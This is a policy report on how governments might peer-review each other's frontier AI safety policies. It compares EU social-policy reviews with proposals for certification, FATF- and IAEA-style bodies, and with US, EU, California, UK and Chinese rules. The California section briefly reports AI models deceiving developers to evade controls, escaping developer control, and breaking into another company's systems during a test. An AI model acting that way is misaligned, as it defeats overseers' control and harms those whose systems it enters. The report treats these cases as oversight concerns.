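The dates do not support counting Hungary's use of Sure Start as a fifth case, although the study's summary gives it as an example of a review helping to develop new policy. Hungary began piloting its own version in 2004, after its ministry had worked with the British embassy, and the review took place in 2006. People involved thought the earlier borrowing had left less to learn at the meeting.

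The four more plausible cases are these:

- **Slovakia** began to use European funds for social work in excluded communities, as the Czech Republic already did. The Slovak delegation had gone to the 2005 Czech review worried about paying for the work from its national budget.
- **Scotland** set up a forum on poverty that first met in September 2009, with about 40 members, including community activists, civil servants and people who had experienced poverty. It modelled the forum on Ireland's, and the Scottish plan that launched it acknowledged the debt.
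- **Belgium** introduced a "Quick Scan" after the 2008 Slovak review. This is a short preliminary check of whether a proposal could do social harm and therefore needs a full assessment.
- **Austria** adopted some features of Bavaria's staff training for care homes after the 2010 German review.

The evidence is strongest for the Scottish case because the government's own plan mentions the Irish forum. Scottish officials already wanted to involve people living in poverty before the visit, which showed them that it could be done and what to avoid. They tried to create a continuing process because the Irish forum had seemed too much like a one-off conference.

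The Belgian case shows how much depended on particular people. The idea came from the general discussion, not from Slovakia's policy. The Commission's representative at the meeting was a Belgian civil servant who was working on the same kind of assessment at home, and the thematic expert was a Belgian academic. These two spread the idea in Belgium, and the official Belgian delegate had no part in it.

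In all four cases, governments borrowed a procedure or a way of organising or funding something, not another country's main policy. Three of the four also involved countries that already had similar programmes or approaches. AI policy has many such procedures, such as a standard form for reporting incidents or a short check to decide which models need full testing. A government could adopt one of these from another country even if it would never copy that country's AI law.

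Differences between countries made it harder to adopt each other's policies than to learn from them. Denmark had no official count of its homeless people when its delegates attended the British review in 2004. They left interested in regular counts and outside evaluation, and Denmark conducted its first survey in 2007. The researchers describe what the Danes learned but don't say that the review led to the survey. Romania learned a good deal from Belgium's minimum income law but lacked the money and administration to apply it.

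The wider survey of participants, sent out 6 to 12 months after each review, gives a similar impression. Most respondents said the information was useful for developing policy. Fewer than half agreed that the review had contributed to policy debate in their own country, and fewer still reported further contact with the host or another member state. Between 11 and 59 per cent of participants responded, depending on the review. If those who gained most were also the most likely to reply, the figures for all participants would be lower.

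### What happened after the meeting

Neither the host, the Commission nor the contractor followed up any of the ten reviews. The Commission tried once but gave up because member states were not interested. Only Norway later carried out a thorough evaluation of the policy the visitors had discussed. So in most cases nobody checked whether the host had acted on a criticism or whether doing so had helped.

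Delegates mostly reported back to their colleagues by word of mouth. The researchers found four written reports by visiting officials and only one meeting, in Romania, to discuss the results. An official from the British Department for Work and Pensions sent the papers to "those people I gathered would read them". Delegates often changed jobs and could take what they had learned with them.

Later reviews often made no use of earlier ones. Four reviews between 2006 and 2009 dealt with social exclusion and the Roma, but the researchers found no reference in any of them to the Czech meeting of 2005. Several countries from the Czech meeting attended the first of the four but sent different people. When knowledge did carry over, it was often because the same expert had worked on both reviews. A programme of AI reviews could probably avoid some of this waste by keeping a small group of experts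 from one review to the next.

The results had more influence on discussions at EU level. The Commission referred governments to the Irish review's conclusions when they were preparing their next national reports. Belgium's 2005 review helped build support for a 2008 Commission recommendation on people excluded from the labour market, although other meetings and initiatives also contributed. NGOs used reviews too. For example, the European Anti-Poverty Network drew on the Belgian meeting in its campaign for minimum incomes across Europe.

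Since the study, the programme has gained permanent networks, such as the one on minimum income, which give some reviews a ready audience. The Social Protection Committee may also now use the results when it follows up EU recommendations. These changes could help with the lack of follow-up, but they do not show that reviews lead to more policy changes than before 2010.

### Learning or window dressing?

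Academic critics have argued that countries host reviews mostly to show off, and that the people who attend are a closed circle of officials who answer to nobody. The European Commission's host-country assessment describes these views in order to dispute them, but doesn't name the critics.

Sabato and Vanhercke reply that governments have many reasons to host a review, and that a meeting can turn critical even if the host wanted praise. They also argue that much of the criticism of the reviews is about an older kind. Before 2004, delegates went through every country's entire anti-poverty strategy in turn, with almost no time for discussion. Their ten cases show that a two-day meeting on a single policy can produce serious criticism.

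However, their own findings support the critics on accountability. The reviews attracted almost no press coverage; the one newspaper article they found, about the German review, appeared in a local paper with few readers. Participants complained that the process was mainly by and for insiders. The programme's website carried minutes of the meetings, which was unusual for the EU, but outsiders rarely used them. One exception was the Irish branch of the European Anti-Poverty Network, which cited the review in its report on the government's plans to reduce poverty. It used the visitors' conclusions to argue that the forum should be part of continuing monitoring. Publication helped in that case because an organisation in the host country had a reason to read the documents and press the government about them.

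The two sides also differ over who controls the process. Sabato and Vanhercke found that the Commission had engineered several reviews as steps towards agreement on EU policy, but they found no evidence for what they call "ghost stories" about it manipulating reviews. The Commission's influence was limited because governments could refuse to host or attend, and Germany could stop a discussion it did not want.

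Critics who want more accountability would presumably welcome stronger follow-up, but it might also make hosts more guarded. Spain, which already faced formal action from the Commission over its equality laws, avoided its hardest subject more clearly than any other host. The Czech government was also under EU criticism, over the Roma, but its review still led to a detailed discussion of what was wrong with the programme. The difference may be that the Czechs faced political pressure while Spain faced a possible court case. If so, a government would find it hardest to speak frankly about its AI testing while a court or regulator was investigating the same tests.

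## Who has proposed international review of national AI safety policies, and what exists already?

An EU host country faces no formal penalty if a peer review finds its policy weak. Most people who have proposed international reviews of AI oversight want countries that do badly to be penalized, usually by losing trade, investment or access to advanced chips. The arrangements governments have set up are much milder, and none appears to involve a group of governments examining another government's policy on frontier AI safety.

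*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models, including scientific panels, bodies that coordinate national regulation, bodies that enforce standards and joint research projects. Peer review is not one of the seven. People who suggest it tend to make it one part of a larger scheme and leave much of the procedure open. Maas and Villalobos also warn that proposals for new institutions often underestimate how much governments now prefer to extend existing rules and organisations. That preference would favour a peer review like the EU's, which an existing organisation could host without a new treaty.

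### Certifying a country's oversight

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for judging how well governments oversee AI, an approach called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organisation would certify countries whose oversight of civilian AI met an international standard, and would leave national governments to regulate individual companies and models. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

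The organisation would first agree a minimum standard with national regulators and companies. The standard could require every country to license large data centres, companies that train powerful models, and the training and release of those models. A company would have to tell its national regulator what data, hardware and training procedure it planned to use, and either the company or an outside tester would assess the risks. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed companies.

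Agreeing on the details could take time. Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example, licensing any model whose training takes more than 10^24 computing operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* compares proposals whose lowest thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Each country would then write the standard into its own law, and its regulator would apply it. Before certifying the country, the organisation would check the law and the regulator's capacity to enforce it. It would probably also judge results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, already does.

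Other countries would act on the verdict. They could ban products made using any AI from an uncertified country and refuse to export advanced chips to that country. The organisation could also require countries to adopt these restrictions to be certified. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement because each hopes the others will do it, but this requirement would make punishment the default. However, the arrangement could collapse if one or two large markets left.

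Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If American officials find that a country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards, they can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

Unlike an EU host, a country seeking certification would have to meet a pass mark and could not present only its best programme. But it would have much more reason to hide its problems. Suppose a regulator has too few engineers to check what companies tell it. Admitting this in an EU-style review could lead to useful advice from countries that had solved the problem, whereas in a certification review the country could lose its access to chips.

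Countries can still learn from certification. The proposed organisation would help them meet the standard, as the aviation agency does. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. The audit had already identified the problem, so the Kyrgyz government had little to lose by discussing it.

The organisation would see fairly little of what happens inside the leading companies. Trager and colleagues expect countries with frontier developers to do their own monitoring, because international inspectors could learn valuable training techniques and pass them on, deliberately or not. The organisation would monitor companies itself only if their government asked it to, an option Trager and colleagues expect to appeal mainly to smaller or poorer countries. In the United States or China, its staff would assess the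 regulator and rely on the government to report what the regulator had found.

The authors suggest some ways to share secrets more safely, such as nondisclosure agreements and private briefings for a few trusted staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses similar precautions when governments give it intelligence. A government could also recommend a safety standard without explaining the technical reason for it. Even so, the authors think countries at the frontier would probably withhold some information that would help protect the public. So the threat of trade sanctions alone would not get reviewers the internal evidence they need.

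The trade restrictions would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can identify an aircraft's country of registration, but would struggle to find out whether an engineer had used an uncertified country's AI to design a pump. The paper acknowledges that export controls would have to develop further before they could work well for software. It called for governments to agree on the regime's structure within six months of a global summit, perhaps starting with a small group of countries. The organisation is still only a proposal.

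### Proposals based on money-laundering control

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes something closer to peer review. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* describes a forum under the G20, the group of major economies, with no treaty and no power to make binding rules. Its members would agree on common standards, and national regulators would put them into practice. A peer review of those regulators would create political pressure to comply.

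Companies might leave a country that did badly, or investors might stay away, because the review had marked it as a higher risk. SCSP compares this to what happened to foreign investment in Pakistan after the FATF put it on its "grey list" of places with weak controls. This would not require government sanctions, but businesses would have to hear about the result and care about it.

The forum would include AI companies as full voting members if they had trained models above a certain size. Governments would hold two thirds of the votes and companies one third. Each government would get votes in proportion to the number of such companies based in its country, with a minimum of one vote. Academics and civil society groups would only advise.

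This could bring people who know what happens inside the companies into the discussion. But it would give companies a vote on the standards the forum would use to judge their own regulators, which is more power than NGOs have in the EU reviews. SCSP does not settle whether companies would take part in the reviews themselves, or what evidence the reviewers would use.

Shlomit Wagman argued in Fortune (2026) that nuclear arms control is the wrong comparison for AI. Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, in facilities that others could identify and with tests that they could verify, whereas private companies develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Wagman prefers a comparison with banks, which compete across borders and cannot individually contain the risk of financial crime. The international response to that risk combined common standards with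 expert review and "real consequences for non-compliance", though Wagman concedes that it is far from perfect.

The G7 might also host such a system. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, points out that the G7 created and then expanded the FATF, and suggests that the G7 could draw on this experience in its work on AI. In June 2026, the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in Evian, France. Brookings (2026) argued afterwards that the G7 should accept an offer of AI standards but make them enforceable.

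All of these proposals depend on standards that governments have yet to agree on, since reviewers cannot judge compliance without them. An EU-style review could start earlier, because participants don't need a common standard to ask how a policy works and whether it would suit their own countries. They might use the first few reviews to find out which standards are realistic.

### Proposals based on nuclear oversight

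Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends the comparison that Wagman rejects. Training a frontier model takes large, expensive data centres and specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, so outsiders can detect it, much as they can uranium enrichment. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres and harmonise national rules. This differs from certifying countries only in degree, since the agency would also want to know whether each government was upholding the agreed safeguards.

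The agency would start with evidence that is easy to get. Its staff would check whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised, and compare those policies with national rules and the findings of AI safety institutes. If a company had promised a certain level of cybersecurity for a dangerous model, for example, the staff could ask whether that level was in place when the company trained the model. Peer reviewers could also do much of this if an institute was willing to share what it knew.

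Later, the agency could use cryptographic checks to find out whether chips were running an undeclared training project, without revealing the content of the work. Inspectors might eventually visit the largest data centres and examine a random sample of chips for tampering. Belfield expects this to take a long time. The IAEA did not have its model agreement on inspections until about thirteen years after its founding.

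A country that failed to meet the agency's safeguards would be unable to import large numbers of the most advanced chips. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not get around this by stockpiling them beforehand. However, Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, China's objections to existing chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The agency would then be unable to monitor one of the main places where companies develop frontier AI. The plan also relies on AI progress continuing to require ever larger amounts of computing power, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker otherwise.

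*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty that would go further still. AI safety institutes would test models at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms would check developers' security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China took part.

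Governments would learn more about a model from these tests than from any peer review, but less about a national policy. A model might turn out to be safe even though the government of the country didn't know anyone was training it. To assess the policy, reviewers would also need to know whether officials would have noticed a dangerous model in time and whether they had the power to stop its release.

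The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a gentler nuclear precedent. The IAEA describes it as an "incentive" convention that relies on "a non-coercive peer review mechanism". This is probably the closest nuclear equivalent of an EU review, but it gets less attention than inspections in the debate on AI. A 2025 World Internet Conference report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, mentions the convention's peer reviews. The main lesson it takes from nuclear safety is that AI needs credible ways of checking compliance, combined with technical help for countries that need it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, a co-author of the certification proposal, led the report, which calls for a system centred on the United Nations.

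*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of the nuclear comparison object that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. It also reports the view that AI governance may end up divided among many overlapping institutions. Belfield replies that governments already share serious security concerns about frontier AI, and that testing models will provide better evidence of how dangerous they are. Disagreement about the dangers would matter less for peer review, because a government can explain how it tests models to another government that is less worried about them.

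### What the OECD and UNESCO do

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, compares national AI policies and has an index of countries. A ministry can use these tools to find out what others have adopted, but they do not make a government answer its peers' questions about whether its frontier safety policy works.

The OECD came closer to doing this in its 2025 review of the EU's AI plan, carried out with the EU AI Office. But OECD staff are not peer governments, and the review was mainly about development and adoption. In a similar review of safety, reviewers could ask officials how they learn about a new model before its release and what they would do if a test went badly.

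UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology helps countries judge how prepared they are to follow the agency's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The methodology covers much more than frontier models and does not involve peer review by other governments.

Independent researchers have developed methods that a peer review could borrow. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* requires evidence for every judgement and scores the detail of a rule separately from its legal force. Long, precise voluntary guidelines would therefore score well on detail and badly on force. Under the framework, a country also cannot make up for weak safety rules with a generous policy for developing AI.

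The framework relies on official documents, so it works best where governments publish a lot. Some governments may soon publish more. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes a Nigerian bill that would require a minister to report annually on compliance and on AI's effects in different sectors. Reviewers would learn more from such a report than from the text of the law, particularly if it described failures.

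### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, and it led to a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs a reporting system, now in its second version, in which companies and other organisations answer the same questions about how they manage risks. The OECD publishes the answers.

The companies describe themselves in these reports, which do not examine any government's policy, but the reports could still be useful in a peer review. If a developer reported that outside experts had tested its model before release, reviewers could ask the host government whether its own institute had taken part and whether it had seen the results. An official who could not answer would reveal a gap in the policy, even if the company's report was accurate.

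Companies that report on themselves can leave out what embarrasses them. A peer review could partly make up for this by inviting companies to discuss their reports, just as visitors in an EU peer review question the host country in person.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The existing body with the most relevant expertise is the network of government institutes that test advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

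The members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Canada has renamed its own institute in almost the same words. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has also "re-focused its work" on the science of testing AI. In July 2026 the network issued a best-practice document.

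None of this is a review of national policy. The members discuss how to test a model well, not whether a government tests the right models, learns the results early enough or acts on them. The new emphasis on science may also make the institutes reluctant to judge one another's governments.

The British and American institutes, however, have already jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also agreed to consider exchanging staff, which would let each see how the other works.

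The institutes may eventually have a practical reason to review one another. *International Agreements on AI Safety* explains that an institute might be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. Other countries would then have to rely on its results, and would presumably first want to know how independent it was and how much access it had to the models. Electrical equipment sold in many countries raises a similar problem. Trager and colleagues note that the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for such equipment, organises peer reviews among the bodies that check it and does not allow countries to repeat the tests.

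Such a review could begin with two or three institutes that already trust one another. Like an EU review, it would cover only part of a country's policy. The participants would be specialists who could tell a good test from a poor one, which officials at a more general meeting might not be able to do.

### The UN Global Dialogue and the AI summits

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel in 2025. The first meeting of the dialogue was planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments and others can use the dialogue to share experience and discuss cooperation. It is open to every UN member, including China and the many countries that have no frontier developer and no institute of their own.

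The dialogue's size makes it a poor setting for peer review, since even the much smaller EU meetings often ran out of time. It also does not appoint anyone to examine a particular country's frontier safety policy. However, it could be a good place to present the results of reviews by smaller groups, so that other countries could learn from them.

The international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 are similarly limited. They have produced declarations and company commitments, but each host government has provided its own secretariat. Belfield recommends a permanent secretariat that could continue the work between summits and check whether companies were keeping their promises. The EU reviews lacked follow-up despite the European Commission's support, which suggests that a secretariat would need explicit instructions to follow up.

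The table compares the EU review with the main proposals and with what exists.

| Arrangement | Purpose | Reviewer | Evidence | Publicity | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU peer review | Learning | Other member states, the Commission, experts and NGOs | Papers, discussion and usually a site visit | Published synthesis report | No formal penalty |
| Jurisdictional certification (proposed) | Compliance with a minimum standard | International AI Organisation | National law and information from the regulator; company monitoring on request | Trading partners learn the verdict | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
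| Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (proposed) | Pressure to follow common standards | Peers within the forum | Not specified | Not specified, but markets would need to know the result | Lost business and investment |
| International AI Agency (proposed) | Verification | Agency staff | Company documents, institutes' findings, checks on chips and later inspections | Institutes would probably publish some test results | Loss of access to advanced chips |
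| AI safety treaty (proposed) | Preventing unacceptable risks | AI safety institutes and accredited auditors | Access to models and audits of developers | Not specified | Pause in development |
| OECD review of the EU's AI plan | Tracking progress | OECD, with the EU AI Office | Interviews and a survey | Published report | No formal penalty |
| Hiroshima Process reports | Openness about how companies manage risk | None; companies describe themselves | Companies' own answers | Published reports | No formal penalty |
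| Network of AI safety institutes | Better testing | None for national policy | Joint tests and technical discussion | Best-practice document | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion and cooperation | None for individual countries | What participants choose to present | Open discussion | None |

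## What could a host government show its reviewers?

A host government can show its reviewers its laws and, if it chooses, its own files, but it cannot show them information that it has never obtained from the companies that build the models.

The evidence about a national frontier AI safety policy comes in three layers:

- **Public texts**, such as laws, official guidance and the safety documents that companies publish
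- **The government's own files**, with the reports it has received, the tests it has run, its staffing and its decisions
- **The developers' internal evidence**, such as full test results, monitoring data and unreleased models

Suppose a company discovers that its new model can break into a well-defended network. A law that requires the company to report this is public. The company's two-page report goes into a government file, while the test logs and the emails about whether to delay the release stay with the company.

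How much of this material reaches the government differs widely between countries. The table sets out the main rules in five places.

| Policy | What must developers do? | What must they tell the government? | What may the government inspect? | What is published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Test the most capable models, reduce severe risks and protect the models from theft | That a model has reached the threshold; serious incidents; technical documents on request | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | Summary of training data; list of the models covered; some company summaries |
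| US federal order of June 2026 | Nothing; taking part is voluntary | Nothing | Models that developers choose to provide | The order, but not the framework or the cyber tests |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Critical safety incidents; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing under this law | Frameworks; a report on each new model; yearly anonymised incident summaries from 2027 |
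| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; companies cooperate voluntarily | Nothing | Models and information that companies agree to share | Some test results, methods and software |
| China's generative AI measures | Assess the security of certain public services and register their algorithms | The assessment and registration details | Public services, with explanations of their data and algorithms | Lists of registered services; technical standards |

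### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives the European Commission broad legal powers to obtain internal evidence. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission can find out about a model while the company is still training it.

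Under Article 55, the developer's main duties are to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details of the Act. Companies that sign it give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, their full safety framework and a report on each model they release. They must send a first incident report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both.

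If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model and request access that can include the source code. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could use these powers only from August 2026, so it has had little time to build an enforcement record.

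The public sees much less. A developer must publish a summary of its training content, but signatories to the code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce risk.

In the EU, the Commission holds most of these files rather than the member states, which would also complicate a peer review. The French company Mistral signed the code, but it reports on its models to the Commission, so a French ministry hosting a review might not have the reports. For frontier AI, the Commission would probably have to host the review itself instead of only organising the meeting.

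A host government would at least have a legal way to share some of what it knows. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but lets it exchange such information with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality agreement.

### The US federal government

The US government has access to unreleased models from several leading developers but publishes very little about what it does with them. By May 2026 the government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but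 did not provide for any public information about the tests.

President Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies must develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and can help it choose those partners. Other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, do not affect which models are covered.

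The administration completed a framework for this around the start of August but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from unnamed people who attended White House briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, meaning those that developers do not release for public download. The government would store the models in high-security facilities, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of who did. Those logs would help a reviewer check whether the tests had taken place.

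Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. If companies follow that advice, the government will learn little about how a model behaved during development or internal use.

#### The refusal to release the framework

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework in August 2026 and sued for it on 1 September. Writing for the nonprofit, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to hand over the key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

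The government did have to list what it was withholding, which gives outsiders a rare look at the files' contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the framework, which is only seven pages long. Another is a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that name the partners cleared to use a model before its release.

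The government gave several reasons for withholding the records, including national security and commercial confidentiality. It said, for example, that it had identified the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. Officials who wanted to show visiting reviewers how they had chosen the partners might therefore need the companies' permission first. The nonprofit had not asked for test results, so the list does not show what tests the government has run.

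The government also publishes less than it used to. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order.

#### Voluntary framework or licensing system?

The order explicitly bars its use to create a compulsory licence for new models. Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created one in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the same think tank, lays out the sequence of events. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which did not return until July. In late June, OpenAI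 limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got the government's approval for a broad release on 8 July.

Conner accepts that none of these steps amounts to a licensing system by itself, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But together they give companies reason to treat the government's requests as more than voluntary. Reviewers who studied only the order would misunderstand the policy. They would also need to see the decisions, including why officials removed Anthropic's models and what they learned about GPT-5.6 before approving it.

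In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for Lawfare, Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question would matter a great deal to an international review. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that allied governments outside the process were also unsure how the framework would work.

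A government could publish some of this information without revealing how the tests work. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the rules apply to them. It also describes a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would introduce independent audits and security testing.

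### California

California takes nearly the opposite approach. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires companies to publish a lot of information but gives the state no power to inspect them.

The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helps someone make a weapon or escapes its developer's control. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models and uses outside assessors. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their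 results.

The companies have a lot of freedom in how they do this. An official analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. Two developers could therefore both comply with documents that reviewers would struggle to compare. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must describe what they removed as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

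#### What the state receives

California gets some information that the public does not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is unusual because the government learns something about models that the public cannot yet use.

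Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, except when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A serious break-in that hurts nobody can therefore go unreported. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a security test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident.

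There is disagreement over whether California can check the information it receives. SB 53's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called for "trust but verify". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law largely supports this objection. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. The attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation, but first has to find out about the violation.

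One way to find out is to ask employees. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list foreign officials, so an employee who spoke to visiting reviewers could not count on this protection.

The state would also have difficulty sharing its files with those reviewers. The law allows officials to pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but doesn't mention other countries. Only staff who need to know may see the summaries about internal use. All three kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law.

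#### The first year

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and officials are still deciding how parts of it should work. *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a study of the law's implementation by a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats several basic choices as still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through information about incidents. It also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

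Singer and colleagues are more positive than ARI. They see the law as a way of producing evidence for later policies, and say the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". But their own call for a stronger system of evaluation suggests that much of the verification has yet to happen. One of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, both of which have a stake in the law.

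Official evidence should improve from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start producing yearly reports with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. By that date, the state's technology department must also recommend whether to change the law's definitions, considering among other things whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. At present, reviewers would often have to rely on the developer's figure to tell whether a model had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations.

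The state could also end up with fewer incident reports on file. SB 53 lets state officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The federal rule would not have to require any reports to California.

Other states are following California's example. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those that New York and Illinois have enacted, which also focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a wider consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such requirements would make published frameworks easier to compare across borders, but would not give governments more access to the evidence behind them.

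A US delegation to a peer review would therefore have two sets of files. Federal officials know about tests of unreleased models, while state officials receive the reports on incidents and internal use. Neither group would necessarily have seen the other's files, and in 2026 the federal and state governments disagree about how far to regulate AI.

### Britain

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research body inside a ministry. The institute has no power to demand models or documents, but it has more evidence than that would suggest.

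The material a host government could show its reviewers depends on companies' promises, some of which are public. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. They also agreed to share more sensitive details with trusted bodies, including their home governments. Most of the leading developers are American, so many of the models Britain's institute tests come from companies whose home government is not Britain's.

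Reviewers would probably be most interested in the institute's own files. Its staff have tested unreleased models themselves, including in the joint tests with their American colleagues, so they do not have to rely on a company's summary. They could explain how long they had with a model, what they were not allowed to see and whether the company changed anything as a result. The institute already publishes a selection of its results and much of its testing software.

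But a company that shares a model voluntarily can set conditions. The institute might need the company's permission to show reviewers an unpublished result, and could lose access to the next model if it shared too much. Members of the public can request the institute's records under Britain's freedom of information law, but that law, much like the American one, has exemptions for national security and commercial interests.

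The institute's access may also depend on decisions in Washington. The people who described the US framework to Axios did not know whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. If foreign governments cannot, American companies might have to withhold their newest models from the British institute until release.

### China

China's regulators have wide powers over AI services that the public can use. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a company that wants to offer a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. During an inspection, the company must explain where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how the algorithm works. The regulator publishes lists of registered services.

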